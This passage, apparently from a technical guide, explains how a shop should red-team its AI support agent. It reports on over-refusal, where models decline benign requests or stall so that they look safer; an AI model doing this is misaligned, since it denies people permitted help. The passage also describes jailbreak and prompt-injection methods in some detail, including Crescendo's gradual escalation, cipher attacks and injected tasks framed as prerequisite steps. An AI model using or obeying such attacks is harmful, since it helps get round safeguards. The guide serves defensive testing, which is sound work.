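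On GPT-4o, this method succeeded on 94% of 50 requests with a mean of 16 calls, compared with 78% and 40 calls for PAIR. With GPT-4-Turbo as the target, removing the branching cut the success rate from 84% to 48%, and removing the filter for off-topic messages more than doubled the number of calls. Those target models are now obsolete, but *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on the method, and NVISO reports that Promptfoo's iterative strategy uses it. After correcting the grader by hand, NVISO found that its assistant passed 86.7% of tests with plain requests and 73.3% with the iterative strategy. The percentages suggest only 15 tests, so the difference may be two more successful attacks.

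**Gradual escalation.** PAIR and Tree of Attacks put the whole request into one message. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that spreads the request over a conversation. The attacker opens with a harmless question on the topic, and each later message refers to the target's last reply and goes a little further. If the target refuses, the attacker deletes the refused question from the conversation and tries another. The automated version allows ten attempts of ten rounds each, for a maximum of 100 target calls per goal.

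A customer of the shop might ask how refunds work, then when supervisors make exceptions, then what an exception would look like for an order like theirs, and finally tell the agent to go ahead. No single message looks like an attack. Russinovich and colleagues measured the effect on LLaMA-2 70b by asking for a short history of English swearing, then for the history of one swear word, and then for a paragraph using "it". The model complied with the last request 99.9% of the time. When the last message referred to the word explicitly instead of saying "it", compliance fell below 1%. The model was apparently following its own earlier text, so a filter that checks only the customer's messages may find nothing wrong.

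Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4, but it succeeded at least once on 49 of 50 tasks when each task was run ten times. A test that ran the attack only once per task would have missed many of the tasks on which GPT-4 was vulnerable.

Later work supports testing whole conversations. Circuit breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal processing, had held single-message attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on a model with this defence were scored as successful, although the scoring model was sometimes wrong. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) at Cisco tested closed frontier models with single messages and with conversations. The two methods ranked the models differently, so a company that chose its model on single-message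 results could pick the wrong one.

Crescendo's backtracking after a refusal needs adjusting for agents. Many chat products let users edit an earlier message, but a shop's customer may not be able to, and deleting a message does not undo a tool call that it caused. After each refusal, the test should restore the order records and, unless real customers can go back, start a new conversation.

**Searching over attack programs.** In all the methods above, people fixed the strategy in advance. In AutoRISE (Gautam and colleagues), a coding agent rewrites the program that generates the attacks. A separate harness, which the agent cannot edit, runs the program for 300 seconds. Three judge models vote on each of the target model's replies, and the harness returns detailed results and a score. Attack success counts for 60% of the score, and variety and coverage for the rest. The agent keeps its edit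 if the score rises and otherwise reverts it, then uses the results to plan the next edit.

In a run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the nine techniques in the starting program stalled at a success rate of 1–2%. The coding agent then added an attack based on a made-up cipher and another that fills the conversation with harmless examples before the real request. These two attacks produced 97% of the run's jailbreaks. The 200 prompts the researchers kept from the run succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 1.4% for the best earlier collection.

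These successes are hard to turn into reliable regression tests. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, even though the average success rate over all 200 prompts was stable. A test that runs one saved prompt once would therefore usually pass even if nobody had fixed the agent.

### Fitting the attacks into a schedule

Suppose the shop has 20 forbidden goals. Testing each one with ten stored templates takes 200 messages. PAIR could need 1,800 and Crescendo 2,000, and each message to an agent can trigger several model calls and tool calls. These searches stop early only when they succeed, so they require the most calls against an agent that resists well. Tree of Attacks, for example, averaged 12 calls per request on the weak model Vicuna and 116 on Claude 3 Opus.

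With saved attacks on every change and searches on a schedule, the methods might be divided like this:

| Way of asking | Target calls for one forbidden goal | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored template | One per template and repetition | Every relevant change |
| Transformation | One per variant and repetition | Saved variants on every change, new ones nightly |
| PAIR | At most 90 | Nightly |
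| Tree of Attacks | Mean of 12 to 116, depending on the model | Nightly, for the most costly goals |
| Crescendo | At most 100 over ten conversations | A few conversations nightly, the full set before a release |
| AutoRISE | Not reported; two runs took about 15.4 hours and $116 in total | Before a major release |

Judging took more than half of AutoRISE's budget because three models graded every reply. A shop that checks its refund log to decide whether an attack succeeded could avoid most of that expense, but it would have to replace the published harness with its own.

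### Experiments on agents

The success rates so far are for requests for harmful text. Agents can cause different, and possibly worse, harm because they carry out a series of actions. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks in categories such as fraud and harassment, extended to 440 by adding hints or leaving out details. Each task requires two to eight mock tools, often in a certain order. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger and then e-mail an order.

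AgentHarm scores completion and refusal separately. For completion, hand-written checks test whether the agent called the right tools with the right details, and they can give partial credit. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an e-mail requests a passport. For refusal, another judge reads every message in the run, because an agent sometimes refuses only after using several tools. The completion score also guards against false alarms, because a jailbreak may stop a model from refusing but leave it too impaired to do any damage.

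In 2024 tests, one jailbreak template adapted from chatbots cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85.2% to 16.7% and raised its harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%. On the tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken agent scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on harmless versions. Some agents rarely refused even without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2, for example, refused about 1% of the plain malicious requests.

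Newer models still carry out some of these tasks when asked plainly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm without jailbreaks, compared with 0.00 on harmful chat requests. The chat requests came from a different set, so the agent setting may not explain the whole gap. Newer versions don't always do better, since xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports lower AgentHarm rates for the earlier model, 0.14 with reasoning on and 0.04 with it off. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), for a later model, has sections on jailbreaks and refusals but none on AgentHarm.

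*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares four models as agents on another set of 194 direct malicious requests. GLM-5.2 refused 71.6% outright, Kimi K3 69.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.8% and K2-Horizon 58.2%. Not all of the remaining runs succeeded, since an agent can start a task and give little useful help. But a team that has seen a model refuse nearly every malicious request in a chat window can't assume it will do the same with tools.

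### Benign controls

Benign controls are legitimate requests that the agent ought to carry out. They catch an agent that refuses every refund, even though it would pass every jailbreak test in the shop's collection. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each malicious task. For the task involving a forged passport, the counterpart is to e-mail a consulate about a lost passport.

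The shop can make the two tests in each pair even more alike by changing only one fact between them. In both tests, the same anxious customer asks for the same refund, but in the control the tracking record shows that the courier lost the parcel. The control passes only if the agent calls the refund tool for the correct order and amount.

Without benign prompts as controls, a team could mistake excessive caution for safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of a set of biology prompts in its baseline condition, more than any other model in one of its comparisons. But it also refused 91.7% of the benign prompts in the set. This was a chat test with only 12 benign prompts, each run five times, so the exact rate matters less than the evidence that ranking models by refusals can mislead.

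Controls also need to resemble the attacks. In *K2-Horizon*, Kimi K3 refused none of 57 benign tasks. In *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a test of agents under social engineering, the same model refused 15.5% of 84 legitimate tasks even after confirmation that the request was genuine, probably because legitimate tasks in a social-engineering test look more suspicious. If the shop's only control were a question about opening hours, the shop would learn almost nothing about how the agent treats an honest customer with an unusual refund.

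Counting refusals of legitimate requests misses cases where an agent fails to help without refusing. Across both languages in *Multimodal-SEA*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 14% of the legitimate tasks but completed only 25%. *SEAM* (2026), which pairs harmful computer tasks with benign counterparts, shows how such failures can distort a safety score. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.6% at low effort. It looked safer at high effort mainly because it got stuck, reaching the step limit in 94.7% of the harmful tasks and 74.7% of the benign ones, often while cycling through the same pages.

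The shop's gate therefore needs two limits, one on forbidden refunds and one on legitimate refunds that the agent fails to complete. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks with tools, reports unsafe completions, benign completions and over-refusals separately. It also measures how often an agent refuses and then fails later in the same task. A test that stops at the first refusal would miss these later failures, so the shop's test should let its customer try again after a refusal.

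### Whose rules to test

The shop's agent works under two sets of rules. The model's maker trains the model to refuse requests that are harmful almost anywhere, such as help with a weapon. The shop adds its own rules through the system prompt and ordinary code. The refund policy belongs entirely to the second set, because a refund is a normal action and general safety training can't teach a model which of the shop's orders qualify.

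The shop's pipeline is most useful for testing the shop's own rules, because nobody else will test them and the shop can fix what it finds. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, similarly note that testing a bank's chatbot with attacks unrelated to banking can produce a misleading success rate. If the shop tested hundreds of requests for bomb recipes, its report would look thorough, but the refund tool would remain untested.

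AgentHarm provides some evidence that a deployer's instructions can change the result. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a system-prompt instruction to refuse harmful requests, GPT-4o's harm score under the jailbreak template fell from 72.7% to 9.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 68.7% to 29.4%. Mistral Large 2's score barely changed. The template was not adapted to the new instruction, so a determined attacker might have reversed some of the drop. Deployers should enforce rules in code where they can. NVISO's assistant, for example, was vulnerable only because it lacked an ordinary permission check on its tools.

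The maker's training still matters when the shop chooses a model, but specialists are better placed to test it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and the group found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A nightly run on a shop's budget is unlikely to do better than these specialists, and if it did find a weakness, the shop could only report it or change models. AgentHarm cannot replace the shop's own tests, because its scoring depends on its own imitation tools.

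A small set of general harmful requests is still worth running when the shop changes its model or rewrites its system prompt, because a deployer's instructions can weaken the maker's training as well as add to it. In xAI's audit of Grok 4.20, the model's violation rate as an agent rose from 0.18 to 0.32 when the system prompt encouraged misuse. xAI attributes the increase to the model having become better at following system prompts, an ability the shop also relies on to enforce its refund policy.

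## Scoring an attack and deciding how many runs are enough

A test can give the wrong result because the judge misclassifies a run, or because there are too few runs to show how the agent usually behaves. Extra runs help only with the second problem and can make the first worse, since the judge may misclassify any of them.

### Checking actions and reading transcripts

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) compared a rule-based program with language-model judges on a simulated refund desk much like the shop's. The agent had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility and refund exactly the authorised amount. Mohammadi inserted mistakes, such as a skipped eligibility check, one at a time into correct runs to get 300 faulty runs alongside 100 correct ones.

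A language model given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. Four of the six kinds of mistake left the reply unchanged, and the model flagged runs with those mistakes exactly as often as the correct runs they came from, so it wasn't detecting those mistakes at all. The shop could test its own judge the same way, with pairs of runs that differ only in whether a forbidden refund took place.

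The same model did much better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 mistakes that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs, but it caught only 18% of the cases in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. The rule-based program caught every mistake of four kinds and none of the other two kinds, also without false alarms. It missed the invented promises because none of its rules checked the reply. The mistakes in the study were ordinary errors. Both language models were small, and the smaller one flagged all 100 correct runs.

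*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on a broader set of agent tasks. A plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the paper's combined system found. That system records the agent's tool calls, the logs of the services it uses and the final state of its environment, and checks the calls and logs against 125 rules about forbidden actions. The true share could be higher, because the 44% figure excludes violations that both the judge and the combined system missed.

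A language model that scores an attack by reading the transcript also reads the attack itself, which may contain text that influences the verdict. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) test attacks on agents inside pipelines. They score these by inspecting the state of the repository wherever they can, because a successful injection cannot corrupt that check. They use a language model only when success depends on meaning, such as whether a code review overlooked a malicious change, and they check each of those verdicts by hand. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) divides scoring in much the same way and does not tell its language-model judge which experimental condition a run belongs to.

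The shop can do the same. The refund log is enough to detect forbidden refunds, but detecting a forbidden disclosure, such as a hint about where another customer lives, may require a judge that can interpret language.

### How often judges are wrong

In the rewording tests by Moshood and colleagues, a majority vote of three automated judges flagged 312 replies, and human reviewers confirmed only 19. The reviewers checked both whether the model had complied and whether the reworded request was still harmful, so they rejected some flags because of the rewording rather than a mistake by the judges. Even if all 293 rejected flags were the judges' mistakes, the judges would have wrongly flagged only about 8% of the replies. False flags outnumbered real ones because successful attacks were so rare.

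Judges can also be too lenient. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology report for FAR.AI's leaderboard, compares a combination of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 responses. The evaluators missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, including a third of those in biology. In a CI/CD gate, this kind of error lets a vulnerable agent through. They also wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks, an error that would stop a sound agent. The overall agreement with human labels was 89%, which doesn't show how uneven the two error rates were.

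A judge's accuracy depends on its procedure as well as its underlying model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six published judges against human labels, using the same underlying model for five of them. On 330 responses that were not outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the attacks it flagged as successful had succeeded. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks in that set and 5.8% in another.

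A judge that is accurate on one set of responses may be less accurate on responses to a different attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test judges on the output of several attacks and models, and found that accuracy often fell close to chance. The researchers labelled only responses that another judge had flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, which are the ones that decide whether a build passes.

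### Correcting the success rate

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 attacks and 20 of them (2%) succeed. Its judge flags 90% of successful attacks (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of failed ones (its specificity), so it will flag 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The shop will report a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 18 of the 67 flagged attacks (about 27%) will have succeeded.

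If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 ÷ 0.85, which gives the true rate of 2%.

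The shop has to estimate the two error rates from runs that people have labelled, and small mistakes in those estimates matter a lot when successes are rare. If people label 100 failed attacks and the judge wrongly flags five, its real false-flag rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. At 2%, the corrected success rate would be about 5%. Above 6.7%, false flags alone would explain the whole result, and the corrected rate would be zero. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a much higher flagged rate of 30%, it took about 200 labelled cases to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points.

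When the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the judge is close to guessing and the correction's denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. It also notes that reusing the judge's error rates for another model assumes those rates are the same for both models.

That assumption can fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both fail on half of all attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge's errors are distributed differently on the two systems, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. If the shop switches to a model with a different writing style, it should label a new sample before concluding that the agent has become safer.

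The correction estimates a rate but does not identify which of the 67 flags are real. If a gate blocks on individual successes, a person has to check the flags, which is far less work than reading 1,000 transcripts.

### Success per attempt and per scenario

Attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second rate grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attacker who makes ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, will succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

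Published comparisons sometimes mix the two measures. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but sampled 392 replies per request for its own attack and only one for the rival. An attack with just a 1% chance of success per reply will succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with no jailbreak but with a setting that made the replies highly random. At least one reply was harmful for 83% of the requests. A team that reports success over many tries should therefore also test the plain request with the same number of tries.

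An average success rate per attempt can also hide differences between scenarios. Suppose the shop tests ten scenarios and finds that 10% of attempts succeed. If every scenario has a 10% rate, ten tries at each would break about 65% of them. If attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other nine, ten tries at each would break only that one. The shop should report results for each scenario as well as the average.

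False flags accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way. If an agent never does anything wrong but the judge falsely flags 5% of runs, the judge will report at least one success in 40% of scenarios after ten attempts, and in 99% after the 90 attempts that PAIR allows. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies this problem in an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request. Attacks that use a judge's score to improve their next message may also end up fooling the judge instead of the agent.

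These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Runs are not independent if the pipeline reuses cached replies, if the agent remembers earlier conversations, or if the judge makes the same mistake whenever it sees a certain phrase. A real attacker's attempts are not independent either. A customer who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts, while one whose account the shop suspends after three attempts will succeed less often.

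### What a clean result proves

Suppose a test passes if at least four of five runs are safe, an 80% rule like the one in Microsoft's announcement of RAMPART. An agent that makes a forbidden refund in 30% of runs would pass about 53% of the time, because it has about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of no unsafe runs and about a 36% chance of exactly one.

The table gives the chance that an agent passes under this rule and under three rules that allow no unsafe runs.

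| True share of unsafe runs | 4 of 5 safe | 5 of 5 safe | 50 of 50 safe | 299 of 299 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 74.1% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 95.1% | 60.5% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 97.7% | 77.4% | 7.7% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 91.9% | 59.0% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 52.8% | 16.8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Five clean runs out of five are weak evidence. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a rate measured on a small sample, puts the upper limit on the attack's success rate at 43.4% with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 299 clean runs, because an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would fail 299 times in a row only about 5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number. The two-sided Wilson interval is a little stricter and requires 381. As a shortcut, dividing three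 by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit, so 100 clean runs put the rate below about 3%.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict to pass and fail, inconclusive, for when the confidence interval includes the threshold. If an agent must behave acceptably in at least 85% of runs and does so in 45 out of 50, its score is 90%, but the result is inconclusive because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A 90% score over 100 runs is still inconclusive, but over 200 runs it passes. A pipeline has to respond to an inconclusive verdict by blocking the build or requesting more runs, because letting those builds through in effect lowers the threshold.

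Running stronger attacks can be more efficient than adding runs. Kaur points out that a failed attack is informative only if the attack would have been more likely to succeed against a vulnerable agent than against a sound one. If an attack works 90% of the time on vulnerable agents and 10% of the time on sound ones, one failure multiplies the odds that the agent is sound by nine. By Kaur's calculation, a weak test that triggers harm once in 1,000 runs on a risky agent and half as often on an acceptable one would need about 4,400 clean runs to provide equally strong evidence. An attack that works 90% of the time on both vulnerable and sound agents would provide no evidence either way.

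Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean runs would provide little evidence about a harm that occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000. The shop has to rely on limits in its application to protect against harms that rare.

All these limits apply only to the attacks and situations the shop has tested. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, examined how much three agent-safety benchmarks leave out. They wrote safety rules that fixed the failures in each benchmark, gave the agent those rules, and generated new tasks with the same tools. More than 20% of the new tasks still ended in unsafe tool calls. A language model judged these calls, so some may be false flags, but the result is a reason not to assume that "below 1%" holds for every customer the agent will meet.

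### False alarms

Large test suites have the opposite problem. If the shop has 200 tests and each wrongly fails 1% of the time, about 87% of builds with nothing wrong will still stop (1 − 0.99^200). *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass and fail without a change to the code. Programmers soon ignore such tests or switch them off.

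The usual remedy, rerunning a failed test and accepting the build if it passes the second time, is dangerous for attack tests. If the agent makes a forbidden refund in 30% of runs, it will do so twice in a row only 9% of the time, so the rerun would hide most of the failures the test had found. The shop can instead keep the original run and check its verdict against the refund log, then ask a person if necessary. A run that crashed needs repeating, but a confirmed forbidden refund is a finding even if it never happens again.

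Some tests can avoid randomness altogether. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's run, including the model's replies and the tool results, then plays back part of the recording while new code handles the rest. The shop could record a run in which the model requested a forbidden refund, then replay that request to check that the new refund limit blocks it. On six recorded failures with simulated model replies, these tests always failed on faulty code and passed on harmless changes. A full replay made no model calls and gave identical results in 20 repetitions. But because the model's replies are fixed, replay cannot show whether a new prompt or model would make the agent less likely to request the refund.

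A build should be allowed more failures on legitimate requests than on attacks. Even the most consistent of the 14 models Ye and colleagues tested completed only 70.4% of tasks in all three trials. Those tasks were more varied than a refund desk's, but requiring every legitimate refund to succeed on every run would probably block many sound builds.

### Comparing versions and stopping early

It makes sense to compare the agent's attack success rate with both a fixed threshold, to see whether the agent is good enough, and the previous version's rate, to see whether a change made it worse. With only a 5% limit, a new prompt could raise the rate from 1% to 4% and still pass. If the shop only compared versions, many small increases could each pass and add up to a serious one.

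Comparing two versions of an agent takes many runs. Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* counts a drop as a regression only if it is statistically significant and larger than a minimum size the team chooses. By its formula, detecting a rise in unsafe runs from 10% to 20% takes about 215 runs of each version, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the rise. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% takes about 640. Bhardwaj also corrects for running many tests at once. With 200 tests, the first to count as a failure must have a result so extreme that chance alone would produce it only once in 4,000 tries. At that level, detecting the rise from 10% to 20% would take about 570 runs of each version. The team should also rerun the old version instead of relying on saved scores, because the provider may have changed the model in the meantime.

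Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs. The team sets an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one. After each run, the pipeline compares how well the two rates fit the results so far, and it stops once the evidence for either is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's example, the agent should pass 90% of runs and the test looks for a drop to 80%. A fixed design needs about 109 runs, while the sequential one needs 52 on average if the agent still passes 90%. Bhardwaj gives an average of 34 if the pass rate has dropped to 80%, but the paper's formula gives about 54, so a reduction of roughly half is more realistic in both cases.

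A team cannot safely reduce the number of runs by calculating an ordinary confidence interval after each one and stopping once it looks good, because every extra check gives an unsafe agent another chance to pass by luck. If the rule allows no unsafe runs, the team can stop at the first confirmed one, since the build has already failed. This saves money on bad builds, but a safe agent still has to complete every run.

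Bhardwaj also compares patterns in the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it uses, instead of reducing each run to a pass or fail. In the experiments, this method detected 86% of regressions in a setting where pass/fail testing detected none. But a change in tool use can be harmless, so the method is better suited to triggering more attack runs than to blocking a build.

### A gate for the support agent

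For each of its 20 forbidden goals, the shop saves one attack and one legitimate request that differs from the attack in a single fact. It could run a small check on each relevant pull request and a larger one before each release.

| | Pull request | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | 20 attacks × 3 = 60 | 20 attacks × 15 = 300 |
| Legitimate requests | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Blocks if | Any confirmed forbidden action, or fewer than 17 requests completed | Any confirmed forbidden action, or fewer than 90 requests completed |
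| Cost at $0.10 per run | $8 | $40 |

The pull request check is meant to catch serious breakages. If an edit makes one attack work every time, the check will always find it. The check will find an attack that works 30% of the time in only about 66% of builds, while the release check would find that attack more than 99% of the time.

If all 300 attack runs are clean, the average success rate across the 20 attacks is below 1% with 95% confidence. For any single attack, 15 clean runs only show that the rate is below about 18%. Suppose one attack works 10% of the time and the others never do. The average is then 0.5%, and the release check would miss the problem about 21% of the time. A customer who found that attack and tried it ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. For each of its most expensive goals, the shop could run the attack 299 times for about $30.

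The limits on legitimate requests allow for ordinary mistakes. An agent that normally completes 97% of these requests would fall below 90 out of 100 in fewer than one release in 1,000. An agent whose completion rate had dropped to 80% would fail this check more than 99% of the time.

Suppose the refund log and other records can settle 16 of the goals, and the other four need a language-model judge. At a false-flag rate of 5%, the judge would wrongly flag about three of the 60 release runs for those four goals. If a single flag automatically blocked a release, the pipeline would block about 95% of sound releases, so a person should confirm these flags first. The judge will also miss some successful attacks, so the 1% limit is less certain for these four goals than for the rest.

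The pipeline should repeat crashed runs and runs without a clear verdict until it has all 300 results. If more than about 15 need repeating, the shop should treat the result as inconclusive and look for the cause, because the attacks may be crashing the agent.

When an attack succeeds, the shop can run it 50 more times on each version, the new one and the one already serving customers. If it works ten times on the new version and once on the old one, the change is almost certainly responsible, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.4% of the time. If it works about equally often on both, customers can already exploit the weakness. Blocking the release would not protect the shop, and the weakness needs an urgent fix whether or not the new version goes out.

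Whether the shop can afford these tests depends on the price per run. Bhardwaj's 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, but Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 for a complex task on a leading model. A short conversation about a refund would probably cost closer to three cents. With 100 relevant pull requests and eight releases a month, the shop would make 11,200 runs, which would cost $336 at three cents each, $1,120 at ten cents and $56,000 at $5. At $5 a run, the shop could run live attacks only when the prompt, model or tools change, and test changes to ordinary code with replayed runs, which cost almost nothing.

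## Experiments with fixed and adaptive prompt-injection attacks

The shop's release check limits how often 20 saved attacks may succeed, but a dishonest seller can try other attacks. The seller can write a delivery note, see whether a customer's order history arrives by e-mail, and rewrite the note if it doesn't. Researchers have measured how much difference such rewriting makes, mostly by letting an attacker revise injections against agents and defences that did well against a fixed set.

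### How AgentDojo tests an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced the simulated environment in which most of these experiments run. It covers office work, a Slack workspace, travel booking and banking. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task. In the banking environment, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write it and the agent has to read it, such as in the bill. The agent carries out the task with tools that change the simulated accounts.

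After an agent finishes a bill-payment task in AgentDojo, one program checks the accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether the attacker got the money. Neither program is a language model, so the injection cannot affect the scoring. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. The first version of AgentDojo had 629 cases, and a later one has 949.

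A low attack success rate can reflect an agent's limited ability rather than its resistance to injections. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they accepted it. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, give a similar warning about newer agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful control in which the agent receives the injection task directly, as if from the user. If the agent still cannot complete the task, a failed injection cannot be used to judge its resistance.

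AgentDojo comes with stored attacks. The standard one is an instruction to the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating these attacks as a fixed benchmark, because a defence that stops any particular attack is very easy to build. Many defence developers have still reported results only on the stored attacks.

### Twelve defences that had passed

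In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Their automated attacks keep the highest-scoring texts and build on them, much as Tree of Attacks does. In one version a language model rewrites the texts, and in another the attacker is a model trained on the scores with reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

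| Defence against injections | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
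| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

AgentDojo's stored attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The new attacks got past prompt sandwiching by presenting the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt sandwiching reminds the agent of the user's request, which doesn't help if the agent already treats the attacker's task as part of that request. At the shop, a delivery note could present the outgoing e-mail as a step in locating the parcel.

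These attackers had two advantages that a seller would lack: a large computing budget and, when they attacked a detector, access to its confidence score. The results show that someone with enough resources can break the defences, but they don't show how often an ordinary seller would succeed.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker much less information. The attacker learns only how many times an injection worked, which a seller could find out by counting the e-mails that arrive. It also has to write one text that works across several user requests, because it does not know what the user will ask. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every stored attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of stored attacks near zero on that agent, but only Progent, which restricts the tools the agent may call, did the same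 against the adaptive attack.

Adaptive attacks may outperform stored ones partly because adaptive attackers make more attempts. To separate the effect of repetition from that of adaptation, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (*GPT-Red*, 2026) gave an attacking model the same number of tries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it saw each result. The model broke more scenarios when it saw the results, especially with many tries. Attackers can also learn from partial success. Zhu and Yang rewarded their attacker for getting an agent partway towards the harmful action, and it achieved a 77.1% success rate on AgentDojo's Slack cases, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automatic method they tried.

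### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. All of these models now have successors.

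The rates look much less reassuring when counted by scenario. Participants broke 13 of 37 scenarios on Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what had happened in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, whether or not it hid this, which is nearly twice its official rate. The shop should count every such action, because a customer's order history can leak even when the agent reports it.

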